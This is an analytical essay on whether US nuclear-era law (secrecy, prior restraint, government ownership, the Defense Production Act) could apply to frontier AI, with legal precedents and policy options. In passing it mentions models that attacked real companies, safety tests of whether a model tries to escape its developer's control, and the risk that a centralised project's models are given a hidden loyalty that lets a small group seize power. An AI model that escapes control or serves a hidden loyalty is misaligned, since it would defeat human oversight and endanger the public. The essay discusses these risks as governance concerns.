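### The case against The Progressive

In early 1979 *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, was preparing an article by Howard Morland called "The H-Bomb Secret". Morland had no access to classified documents. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees, read public sources and worked out an idea that few people outside the weapons programme knew. He thought secrecy kept citizens out of the debate about nuclear arms. When the department saw the draft, it offered to rewrite the sensitive parts, but the editors refused.

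The government asked a federal court to stop publication, citing the Atomic Energy Act. It accepted that much of the material was public but argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson's Princeton University essay, *AI “Born Secret”?*).

An order of this kind is a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

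Judge Robert Warren thought Morland's article met that test, and on 26 March he granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but believed it could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would infringe a cherished right, but that a mistake in the other direction might lead to nuclear war and kill the people who hold that right.

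Warren's comparison is incomplete because he weighed how bad a nuclear war would be but not how likely the article was to cause one. By that reasoning, almost any imaginable catastrophe would justify suppressing almost any speech. Stewart's standard is much stricter because it requires that disclosure "surely" cause the harm. The difference would matter a great deal in a case about AI research, where the feared harm may be human extinction and experts disagree widely about the odds.

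The secret became public before the end of the year. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found weapon reports on open shelves at the Los Alamos library, because officials had declassified them by mistake. Warren kept the injunction in place. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a local newspaper, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who had independently assembled much of the same information. The government abandoned the case the next day, and the magazine published Morland's article in its November issue.

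No appeals court ever ruled on the injunction, and the decision does not bind other courts. The courts have therefore not settled whether Congress can make secret what a citizen puts together from public sources, or whether a publisher who wants to inform voters has "reason to believe" that the information will harm the country. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher 2025), a legal study of possible AI laws, describes the case as the only one in which a court has squarely addressed born-secret research.

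### How much nuclear secrecy achieved

Three years earlier, in 1976, Princeton undergraduate John Aristotle Phillips had designed an atomic bomb on paper using public sources. The government classified his work, according to Zhang and Henderson. Phillips, who described himself as a below-average physics student, wanted to show that the country needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

The government had privately reached a similar result in the 1960s. In the Nth Country Experiment, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets to design a bomb from published sources. By 1967 they had a design that experts considered credible. Unlike a real newcomer, they never had to build test equipment, because weapons scientists gave them the likely result of each test they described.

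Neither Phillips nor the Livermore physicists had to obtain fissile material, which was the main barrier to building a bomb. Their work suggests that by the 1960s secrecy mostly delayed, rather than prevented, the design of a basic bomb. It is weaker evidence about advanced weapons, which need more than a credible design on paper.

Secrecy probably achieved more when the science was new. Mark and Scher cite an account by Arvin Quist, a classification specialist, of how physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld papers from publication in 1940. One of the papers reported that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists measured graphite themselves, got a wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Some historians think cost also influenced the German choice, so withholding the paper may only partly explain it.

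The physicists who kept that secret did so voluntarily, before any law required it. They were few, knew one another and agreed on the danger. There are far more AI researchers, and they disagree about whether there is a danger.

Secrecy would still be more useful for AI research than for nuclear weapons data, if anyone could maintain it. A leaked training method can reduce the compute needed to train a model, while a leaked bomb design does not reduce the amount of plutonium needed to build a bomb.

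### Could the government classify AI research?

On a podcast in December 2024, Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm a16z, said that members of the Biden administration had told him in meetings that spring that the government intended to control AI closely. He said he objected that the government could not control mathematics that universities everywhere teach, and they replied that it had classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era and could do the same with the mathematics behind AI.

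The claim depends on Andreessen's account of private conversations, and his firm had a financial interest in opposing AI regulation. The administration never published such a proposal. In July 2024 its Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights for the time being, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to classify the underlying mathematics. An official may still have made the remark, perhaps as a warning or a historical aside.

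The remark would be an exaggeration if taken as a historical claim. Restricted Data is a large category, but universities kept teaching nuclear physics throughout the Cold War, and the Act directs the government to support research on nuclear processes.

Mark and Scher treat classification as a serious option. Their study compares chips to fissile material and algorithmic advances to nuclear science. Under the scheme they examine, Congress would authorise agencies to classify certain kinds of AI research, including research done outside government, and researchers could publish only what the government had declassified. Aaron Scher also worked on the draft treaty against superintelligence.

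They conclude that enforcing such a scheme could produce a "classic prior restraint", an outright ban on publishing private speech. The First Amendment clearly protects academic research, and it probably protects commercial research too, perhaps less strongly. Labeling a paper secret would not by itself stop anyone from publishing it. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, and newspapers were free to print them until the government went to court. To block an AI paper, the government would also have to go to court and meet Stewart's test.

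To block a particular paper, the government would have to prove that publishing it would cause direct and immediate damage. In 2025 Mark and Scher thought the government would struggle to do so because AI had not yet demonstrated its destructive power, whereas everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Anthropic has since disclosed that its models attacked real companies, so a government lawyer would have more evidence today. But those attacks are evidence that some models are dangerous, and the lawyer would still have to show that publishing the paper would cause the damage. Before a paper on efficient training could lead to a catastrophe, somebody would have to apply the method, obtain the chips, train a model, find that it is dangerous, and then misuse it or lose control of it. Morland's article was also several steps from an explosion, and Warren allowed the injunction anyway, but a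 judge who took Stewart's words literally probably would not.

The government would have a better case against a paper that gave working instructions for removing the safeguards from a widely available and very dangerous model, because the damage could follow within hours.

Defining what must be kept secret would also be difficult. A direct copy of section 11(y) would cover "all data concerning" the design, training or use of frontier models, including much of an ordinary university course. A narrower definition would need officials who can recognise an important advance. The 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, tested it mainly on translating between European languages, so a censor would very probably have let it through.

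The government could afford enough reviewers to handle the volume of research. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, received more than 20,000 papers in 2025. If each reviewer read one paper a day and worked 230 days a year, fewer than 100 reviewers could read them all. It would be much harder to hire reviewers who could correctly judge which papers mattered, and every mistaken refusal would hold up harmless work.

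Secrecy laws are also hard to enforce. Mark and Scher point out that a trial over leaked secrets can reveal more of them, so officials often prefer to discipline leakers quietly. Even in nuclear cases, prosecutors often use other laws. In 2008, they charged Ben-Ami Kadish under the espionage statutes with passing documents to an Israeli agent, although the documents included Restricted Data on nuclear weapons.

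The government can keep research secret much more easily when it funds the work. People who accept a security clearance agree to restrictions on what they publish, and in *Snepp v. United States* (1980) the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer who had published a book without permission. Companies achieve something similar with confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law. Leading AI developers already withhold many details of how they train their models, for commercial reasons. This secrecy is imperfect, since engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but it raises none of the constitutional problems of silencing a researcher who never agreed to secrecy.

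### Algorithms, weights and free speech

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run AI models, but probably not the models' weights. Their main precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of State*.

Daniel Bernstein wrote Snuffle, an encryption program, while he was a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley. US export law then classed strong encryption with weapons, and he needed a licence to publish his program online, where foreigners could read it. He sued, arguing that the licence was a prior restraint on academic speech. The district court agreed that his source code was speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one.

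People write and read programs as source code, which software then translates into object code, the ones and zeros that a processor runs. Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code because it gives instructions to a machine. They put model weights in the same class. People don't discuss a trillion parameters one by one, and even specialists understand little of how they work together. Training algorithms, by contrast, are short texts in the programming language Python, and engineers debate them and students learn them.

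Mark and Scher acknowledge that *Bernstein* is not binding, but they are wrong to treat it as persuasive support for their view of weights. Snuffle did not involve object code, and the panel expressly left open whether the First Amendment covers it. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing.

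Their distinction may still be right, even without the precedent. It is hard to apply to source code, which both expresses ideas and operates a computer. A mathematician can read Snuffle to learn an idea, and a computer can run the same text to hide a message. Later courts accepted that code does both. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer code, but it upheld an order against a website that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The court reasoned that the law targeted what the program did and affected the exchange of ideas only incidentally.

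Weights look much more purely functional. Printed at 500 numbers to a page, a model with 100 billion weights would fill 200 million pages, and reading them would teach a person nothing. But people also publish other data that nobody reads number by number, such as telescope measurements, and a ban on publishing those would plainly raise a free-speech question. Some researchers use open weights as scientific evidence, too. They download them and analyze the numbers with software to find out how a model represents facts or why it gives deceptive answers.

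A sensible court might therefore give model weights some protection, but less than it gives a paper. Mark and Scher find that courts have usually sided with the government over functional software, even when the courts disagreed about whether the software was speech. Their examples include restrictions on files for making untraceable guns and an indictment for exporting software that simulates nuclear reactions.

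For a legislator, the distinction between publishing code and running it is more useful than the distinction between two kinds of code. A training algorithm does nothing until someone runs it on a great many chips. Congress can limit the training run, which is conduct, and leave everyone free to discuss the algorithm. Compute limits like those in Scher's draft treaty would do that, although the treaty would also restrict research. Publishing a model's weights, however, gives the public almost everything needed to use the model, so a rule that covered only running them would come too late.

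### Licences for releasing a model

Mark and Scher think the government would have a better chance in court if it required developers to get approval before releasing a model. If courts treat models or their answers as speech, this requirement would be an "administrative prior restraint". Such restraints can be constitutional if the law sets clear standards for the agency, requires it to decide promptly, lets applicants go to court, and makes the government justify any refusal. Many of these safeguards come from old disputes over permits for films and parades.

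How strictly courts would review the rule would depend on what the agency tests. When a rule applies regardless of the message, such as a limit on noise at concerts, courts ask only whether it is substantially related to an important public interest. If a rule singles out a subject or opinion, the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and the government usually loses.

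Mark and Scher admit that a court might apply the stricter standard to a test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon, because that test is about the content of text. A test of whether a model will try to escape from its developer's control is mostly about behaviour. They compare the weapons test to the way the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 avoids questions about the Tiananmen Square protests. Requiring a model to withhold weapon instructions is very different from requiring it to withhold political criticism, but both rules control what it writes. Safety training can also shift a model's political slant by accident, which would give a developer a reason to object.

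Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to establish the compelling interest. A charity wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two groups that the government had listed as terrorist organisations. The Supreme Court let the government forbid this because even harmless help frees a group's resources for violence. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher argue that a dangerous open-weight model would help attackers in much the same way.

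The comparison shows that the Court will accept a future harm as a reason to limit speech when national security is at stake, but it is otherwise rather weak. The charity meant to work directly with two named groups, and the Court stressed that people remained free to speak independently in the groups' favour. A developer who puts weights on a public website is not coordinating with anyone. The government would do better to argue from *Corley* that it is regulating a tool.

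Mark and Scher advise legislators to draft laws on the assumption that courts will give AI strong protection. This is prudent because a law with prompt decisions and a right of appeal would survive whether that protection proves strong or weak. It would also treat developers more fairly than a secrecy law, since a company whose application is denied would at least learn why.

### When a model produces nuclear secrets

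The government may not need a new secrecy law for nuclear data produced by AI. Zhang and Henderson argue that an AI model could produce Restricted Data, because the legal definition covers nuclear data regardless of who or what produces them. A model could do this by combining public facts into a new account of a weapon, as Morland did. The government could subpoena the developer's records, seek an injunction before release, and perhaps prosecute.

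They distinguish between two ways of offering a model. If the developer keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only the forbidden answers are secret. If it publishes weights from which anyone can retrieve nuclear secrets, the weights, or some of them, may have been secret since training. In that case, the developer could not lawfully share them.

That is plausible when a model can reproduce a secret document from its training data. It is much less plausible when the model was trained only on public physics and works out the rest on request. The file then contains the ability to produce a secret that does not exist until a user asks for it. Similarly, Phillips's term paper became secret, but nobody suggested that Phillips himself was classified information. Zhang and Henderson recognise this problem and ask the government to say when an AI system's combination of public facts becomes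 classified.

They also think prosecutors could establish what the developer knew. Warren seemed to infer from the article's harmful content that the magazine had "reason to believe" it would cause harm. AI companies, by contrast, have announced the danger themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that models were getting "substantially closer" to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons.

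Zhang and Henderson seem too confident in seeing a "high chance" of liability. Warren was deciding whether to grant a temporary order in a civil case. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the developer had reason to believe the data would injure the United States or help a foreign nation. A company's general warning about future models shows that it takes the subject seriously, but is weak evidence that it expected a particular answer to reach a particular enemy. The defence could also cite the Energy Department's rules, under which the Secretary would normally have to decide whether privately produced data are Restricted Data.

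An injunction is a more realistic threat to an AI developer than prison. The government would only have to persuade a judge that the developer was about to violate the Atomic Energy Act, and a few weeks' delay can matter to a company with a release date. For a model with open weights, an injunction would also be the government's last chance to prevent their spread, because published weights can't be recalled.

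Zhang and Henderson add that the Act may override state laws on the same subject. Their example is California's SB-1047, which would have made developers liable for mass-casualty harms, including those from nuclear weapons. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The argument is reasonable for a state rule on nuclear information but weaker for liability after an accident. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court upheld a state's power to award punitive damages against a plutonium plant, although only the federal government could regulate the plant's safety.

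An AI developer that wants to obey the law cannot check whether its model reveals Restricted Data without a list of that data, which it is not allowed to see. Asking an expert does not help, because the Code of Federal Regulations includes a "no comment" policy for officials who hold such data. If they confirmed that one of the model's answers was correct, they would be disclosing a secret.

To have its models' answers checked, Anthropic has worked since 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for warheads, whose specialists can test the answers against what they know. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that the two had developed a classifier, a program that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones. The NNSA described warning signs and Anthropic built the classifier around them, so the agency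 did not have to hand over secrets. Anthropic reported that the classifier sorted about 96 percent of conversations correctly in preliminary tests. The company began using it on real conversations with Claude.

That figure comes from the developer, and accuracy on a test set can mislead when the target is rare. Suppose that one nuclear conversation in 100,000 is a serious attempt to get weapon information, and that the classifier catches every one but also flags one harmless conversation in 1,000. It would then raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. Staff could review them all if the total were small, so the classifier would still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine, but it would be a poor basis for automatically reporting customers to the police.

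The arrangement is also hard to extend. The NNSA can work closely with a handful of large companies, but Zhang and Henderson worry about smaller developers who reach the same ability without contacts in government. They want published thresholds and a regular testing procedure. Officials would have to write those thresholds vaguely enough not to reveal what they were protecting, and a small developer might then not be able to tell whether its model had crossed one.

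A classifier works only while the developer controls the computers on which the model runs. Someone who downloads open weights can run the model without it. Before releasing the weights, the developer of an open model would have to keep dangerous material out of the training data, or remove the knowledge after training so that further training could not easily restore it. Even careful filtering might fail if the model is good enough at physics to work out the missing parts.

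## State ownership through private contractors

The US government owns every American nuclear warhead, but most of the people who design and build them work for companies and universities that run the government's laboratories and factories under contract. Writers who want the state to own AI as it owns warheads rarely mention this arrangement. If the government copied it for AI, the shareholders of AI companies would lose much more than the engineers, who could go on doing the same work for the same managers.

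### What section 91 allows

Section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act (Title 42 of the U.S. Code) makes the nuclear agency responsible for military research and weapons production. The agency needs no special permission for the research, but it needs the President's consent each year to produce weapons, and may do so only to the extent he directs. Presidents usually give this consent by signing a classified plan that sets how many warheads of each type the country will keep.

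The Department of Energy, which inherited these jobs, cannot give weapons to the armed forces on its own initiative. The President decides how many to deliver and when. He may also authorise the Department of Defense to make weapons itself, but not to produce special nuclear material for them, except as a by-product of running its own reactors. Congress separated the maker from the user in 1946 because it wanted civilians in charge of atomic energy. In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission even kept custody of the finished bombs.

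Congress supervises the programme through budgets and legislation, sometimes in great detail. In 1993 it banned research and development on low-yield nuclear weapons, and lifted the ban ten years later, according to notes in the U.S. Code. Another law of the period limited underground tests to 15 over four years, mainly to check the safety of improved warheads. To test the reliability of another weapon, the President had to certify to Congress that the test was vital, and Congress then had 60 days to disapprove (U.S. Code).

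Congress could pass an ordinary statute forbidding private companies to train a certain kind of model, without the government owning any AI programme. Ownership would also let the government decide what a programme works on next and who gets the results.

### The operating contracts

Under what officials call "management and operating contracts", the government owns the site, the buildings, the nuclear material and the finished weapons, while a company supplies the managers and staff. The government pays the company's allowable costs plus a fee, part of which depends on performance.

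Triad National Security, formed by the University of California, the Texas A&M University System and the research institute Battelle, runs Los Alamos. Lawrence Livermore National Security, whose owners include the University of California and the engineering company Bechtel, runs Livermore. PanTeXas Deterrence, a joint venture whose members include the nuclear manufacturer BWX Technologies and the engineering company Fluor, took over operations at the Pantex plant in Texas in 2024. Workers there assemble and dismantle warheads.

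The government can replace an operator without losing the laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006. After a series of security and financial scandals, the Department of Energy invited other bidders and gave the contract to a new company in which the university was a partner with Bechtel. In 2014 a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed wrongly burst in an underground repository and contaminated it. The department withheld about 90 percent of the company's fee for that year and later put the contract out to bid again. Triad took over in 2018, and the buildings, files and nearly all the staff stayed. The University of California is also a partner in Triad, so the department has never fully replaced it.

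Few companies would accept this work if one accident could bankrupt them. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the Department of Energy indemnifies its contractors against public claims after a nuclear accident. In 2005, Congress set the limit at $10 billion per accident, adjusted for inflation. The indemnity applies even when the contractor was careless, but the department can fine contractors that break its nuclear safety rules. A company asked to run an AI model that the government considered a weapon would probably want similar protection, and taxpayers would then bear most of the cost of a disaster.

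The government therefore has a monopoly on owning and commanding nuclear weapons, but not on the labour that produces them. An operator cannot sell a warhead, keep its design or set conditions on its use. If Anthropic had built Claude under this kind of contract, it would have had no terms of use to defend against the Department of War, though its engineers could still have resigned.

### Who paid for the plants

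Congress did not have to buy out any private owners in 1946, because the government already owned the plants that made the bomb. The Army had built them during the war with public money and hired companies to run them. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, charged its costs plus a fee of one dollar. On the last day of 1946, President Truman ordered the Army to transfer the Manhattan Project's property to the Atomic Energy Commission, another part of the government.

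Some officials talk as though AI could start the same way. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), Rebecca Gibbons, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, cites a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and an energy secretary who called the present race "Manhattan Project 2".

But private investors have paid for frontier AI. Anthropic raised more than $107 billion from its stock market listing in November 2026 and a private share sale, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). That is about three times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. The buyers in the private sale included Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and the chip manufacturer TSMC.

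The Korea Times also reports that Anthropic has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments with partners such as Amazon and Google. If the government bought Anthropic, it would get the model weights and perhaps the staff, but it would not own most of the computers that train and run the models. It would have to either keep paying for them or take over data centres from some of the largest companies in the world.

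### What it would take to nationalise an AI company

A president cannot nationalise a company by decree. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

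Justice Robert Jackson argued in a separate opinion, which later courts have followed closely, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants during strikes and had decided against it, which counted heavily against Truman.

A modern president who seized an AI company would face a similar difficulty. When Truman seized the steel mills, the Defense Production Act of 1950 let the government requisition property by a set procedure. His lawyers called that procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress let the requisition power lapse in 1953, and a court could read that as a sign that Congress no longer wanted presidents to have it.

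The military draft law still gives the President a narrower power. If a company refuses a compulsory order for goods that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons agency, the President may take possession of its plant and run it, with fair compensation. Anthropic could argue that a model with millions of civilian customers is not exclusively for the armed forces. The law also allows the President to take plants but not shares, so it would be an awkward way to take over a company that rents most of its computers.

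Nationalisation would therefore need a new act of Congress. Mark and Scher conclude that even a licensing system for AI would need one, because courts expect Congress to be explicit when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic and political importance. Buying the industry is a bigger step than licensing it. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the Department of Energy consider nationalisation among other options, but would not authorise it.

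Congress would also have to pay. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation", which courts usually measure by the property's market value on the date of the taking. Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading based on its outstanding shares, or $1.8 trillion counting employees' stock options and restricted shares, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). The smaller figure leaves out what the government would owe employees for those holdings, but the larger one may be too high because option holders have to pay to turn their options into shares.

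OpenAI is reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion before new investment. Buying both companies would cost roughly $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion, compared with total federal spending of about $7 trillion a year. The purchase would still leave out Google and Meta, whose AI divisions have no share price of their own.

The valuation date could change what the government pays by hundreds of billions of dollars. The Paypers reports that prospective investors valued Anthropic at up to $2 trillion in early October 2026 and at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion after a fall in technology shares in November. A government that spent months threatening to nationalise the company might push the price down before buying. Courts try to ignore changes in value caused by the government's project, but they would struggle to separate the effect of nationalisation fears from the effect of fears about an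 AI bubble.

Banning a product usually costs a government much less than taking it over, so a legislature that only wants to stop something dangerous has a strong financial reason to ban it rather than take it over. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court allowed a state to ban the manufacture of alcohol without compensating a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it required compensation when the government took part of raisin growers' crops. If Congress ordered a company to delete a dangerous model, it might owe nothing. If officials copied the weights for their own use, the company could claim for the loss of a valuable trade secret, even though it would still have its file.

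### What the Defense Production Act can compel

A president who wanted some control without buying anything would probably use what remains of the Defense Production Act. A company that receives a priority order from the government under the Act must normally accept it and fill it before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal can bring up to a year in prison. The President can also allocate scarce materials and facilities.

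The Defense Production Act lets the government fund production as well as order it. In October 2026 the Trump administration said it would use the Act to spend $150 million on increasing petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas*. Officials can also demand information under the Act. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order that required AI developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

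For AI, the government could make a cloud company run military work before commercial work, or make Nvidia fill a government order for chips first. The President might also use allocation to direct most advanced chips to a single project, if he found that they were scarce and essential to defence and that he could not meet defence needs otherwise. Other developers would remain private companies but would have too few chips to train frontier models. Such an order would certainly be challenged in court, but it is probably the closest a president could come to centralising AI under existing law.

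The Act is less useful for making a company change its product. In February 2026 the Department of War threatened to use it to make Anthropic give up its two exceptions. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a priority order if it does not supply the item or if the customer will not accept its usual terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it does not sell a version of Claude without those limits, and the government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract. No court has ruled on the question because the government never carried out the threat.

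The Act does not let the President take over a company's shares. Its priority orders do not cover employment contracts, so they cannot make researchers work for the government. Putting government orders first also does not produce more chips. Oil experts similarly told CBS News that refineries have no spare capacity to use, whatever the government pays them.

In *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into "a general-purpose tool" by stretching the meaning of national defence. The fuel programme supports his complaint, since the administration presented it as a way to lower prices for drivers. AI is much more closely related to defence than petrol prices are, so a company that argued for a narrow reading of "national defence" would probably lose.

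### Full ownership, contracts and partnerships

Under full nationalisation, the government would buy the companies and employ their staff. It would also acquire businesses it may not want. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, much of it from customers who use its models to write software, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever, joining trillion-dollar club*. Officials would have to decide what to charge these customers, which ones to serve first and whether to serve their foreign competitors.

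Under a contractor arrangement, the government would own the weights and the most powerful data centres, while a private company would employ the staff and train and run the models for a fee. This would settle who commands the models, and the government could dismiss a bad operator, as it did at Los Alamos. It would not be much cheaper than full nationalisation, because the weights account for most of an AI company's value. The arrangement would work better for a new generation of models that the government paid for from the start, as it did with the nuclear laboratories.

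The government could also rent its models to private firms, which would sell services based on them. It similarly leased nuclear fuel to private companies that ran reactors, but Congress ended that system after the civilian industry had grown. The civilian AI industry is already far larger than the nuclear power industry was then.

In a public-private partnership, companies would put in money and share control with one or more governments. Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, allied democracies and the main Western AI and chip companies. He ranks it against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties:

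| What the project should be | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely accepted as fair | Partnership | National | Private |
| Well protected against theft | National | Partnership | Private |
| Thoroughly tested before release | Partnership | National | Private |
| Free of a harmful race | Partnership | Private | National |
| Unlikely to provoke a conflict | Partnership | Private | National |
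| Hard for its owner to abuse | Partnership | Private | National |
| Likely to happen at all | Private | National | Partnership |

The ranks are Belfield's own judgments, and he says his field has no consensus on them. The national project, which is closest to the nuclear model, ranks first only on security. He ranks it last on misuse because one government could turn it against its own democracy, and last on peace because other states might see it as a threat. The partnership ranks first in five of the seven rows, but he thinks it is the least likely option to happen, and its advantages depend on governments agreeing to set it up.

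His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which the US government leads, Lockheed Martin is the main contractor, and allies share the cost in return for technology, subcontracts and earlier deliveries. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. His financial argument is stronger. Governments borrow enormous sums in wars but have been unwilling to do so for long-term problems such as clean energy, while private investors already want to pay for AI. Anthropic's computing commitments have made this argument much more convincing since he wrote it in 2024.

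President Trump has raised the possibility of the government taking small stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic. When TIME asked him about investing in them, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel and got no seat on its board. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent of the company, worth about $62 billion at the valuation it is seeking.

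Such a stake would give the public a share of the profits but no power to stop a dangerous release. It could also weaken regulation, because the government would lose money whenever it delayed a product. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of interest because it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

### The case for public control

Private companies are making decisions about AI that could affect everyone, and the public cannot vote their executives out. Gibbons compares these executives to the President, who alone can order a nuclear launch. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic are not launching weapons, Gibbons notes, but each is one person deciding whether to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people if others misuse it. A government programme would at least answer to an elected president and a Congress that could cut its budget or forbid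 parts of its work, as Congress did with low-yield nuclear weapons.

The companies also say that competition keeps them from slowing down. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), which republishes an Axios report of 2 December, many of the staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic think it is no longer safe to release the strongest models the two companies have built, and some want to stop training new ones. Amodei has confirmed part of this and says Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks. Money would not prevent a government project with no customers from waiting longer, whereas a listed company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing bills cannot wait for long while its rivals carry on.

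Security may be the best reason for putting frontier AI in one place. Suppose four companies each have a 10 percent chance of losing their best model to thieves in a given year, and the thefts are independent. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. A single project would be safer even if it attracted enough extra spies to triple its risk to 30 percent. But a project that combined everyone's chips would also have a more powerful model to steal.

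*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle very advanced AI, reaches no firm answer on whether a single project would be more secure than several. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do practically all intellectual work as well as people can. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and better access to government protection, but it might also provoke earlier and more determined attacks. The government could also give private companies the same protection, or require them to pay for it. State ownership did not protect the first atomic secrets, which Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed to the Soviet Union during the Second World War.

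Forethought also doubts that a single project would end harmful competition. Teams inside it could race each other, and it would lose the benefits of rivalry, since companies examine each other's models for faults and publish safety research partly to look responsible.

### Lost talent and a faster international race

Nationalisation could drive away the people who make AI companies valuable, and the government could not forbid them to leave. Many leading AI researchers in the United States are foreign citizens, who normally cannot get the security clearances that nuclear weapons work requires. Pay would be a problem even under the contractor model. Federal law limits how much a contractor can charge the government for one employee's pay. The limit was recently somewhat under $700,000 a year, and the best AI researchers earn many times that. Agencies can make narrow exceptions for scientists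 and engineers, but Congress would probably have to write a much broader one.

The nuclear laboratories have had trouble with recruitment too. According to notes in the U.S. Code, in 1996 Congress set up a commission to work out how to attract qualified people to the weapons complex, and created a fellowship programme for skills it needed. AI researchers have many other employers who want their skills, some of them abroad, while weapons scientists had few.

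A national project might also lead China to speed up its AI development. Forethought accepts that pooling the West's chips could speed up American development and widen the US lead, and that a country with a large lead has time to pause for safety. But China might respond by centralising its own work and trying harder to steal American models. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it hard to explain a pause. Forethought concludes that a national project could either intensify the race or ease it.

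### The danger of concentrated power

Critics of state ownership worry most about how the government would use it. Some object to government control in general. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or even public ownership. That is a reason for scepticism, but it does not show that the call for state ownership of AI is wrong. The US government did own an entire new technology for eight years after 1946.

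One worry is that AI would give its owner powers that warheads do not. A president could use a sufficiently capable AI to read citizens' messages, run a government department or replace officials who refuse an illegal order, none of which a hydrogen bomb can do. Americans have been able to tolerate a state monopoly on nuclear weapons partly because the weapons are nearly useless for governing the country.

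Forethought describes how a single project would remove existing checks. No rival company would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose the project's misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell its best models to the public, so the gap in ability between it and everyone else would grow. Someone inside could also more easily give the models a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve one person or group, because fewer independent experts could discover it. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently.

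A companion piece, Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, considers the extreme case. If AI improved fast enough, the first project to build AGI could determine what happened next for the whole world, and would share power only if it chose to. The piece describes this as speculative. If progress were slower, or several countries had similar AI capabilities, one project would have much less power.

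Gibbons's comparison between AI executives and the President also counts against state ownership. She reports that members of Congress have proposed limits on the President's power to use nuclear weapons first, that most Americans are uncomfortable with leaving the decision to one person, and that some other nuclear states require more than one person to make it. If the government took over AI on the nuclear model, decisions that several executives now make separately could all pass to one person, the President, who already controls the warheads.

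Amodei would not fully trust governments or companies with such power, and he cites the East India Company as a business that took on the powers of a state. He suggests that courts or a legal panel should have an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. He also thinks that anyone facing action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. A state monopoly would make that very hard to guarantee, because the government would supply its opponents' AI as well as its own.

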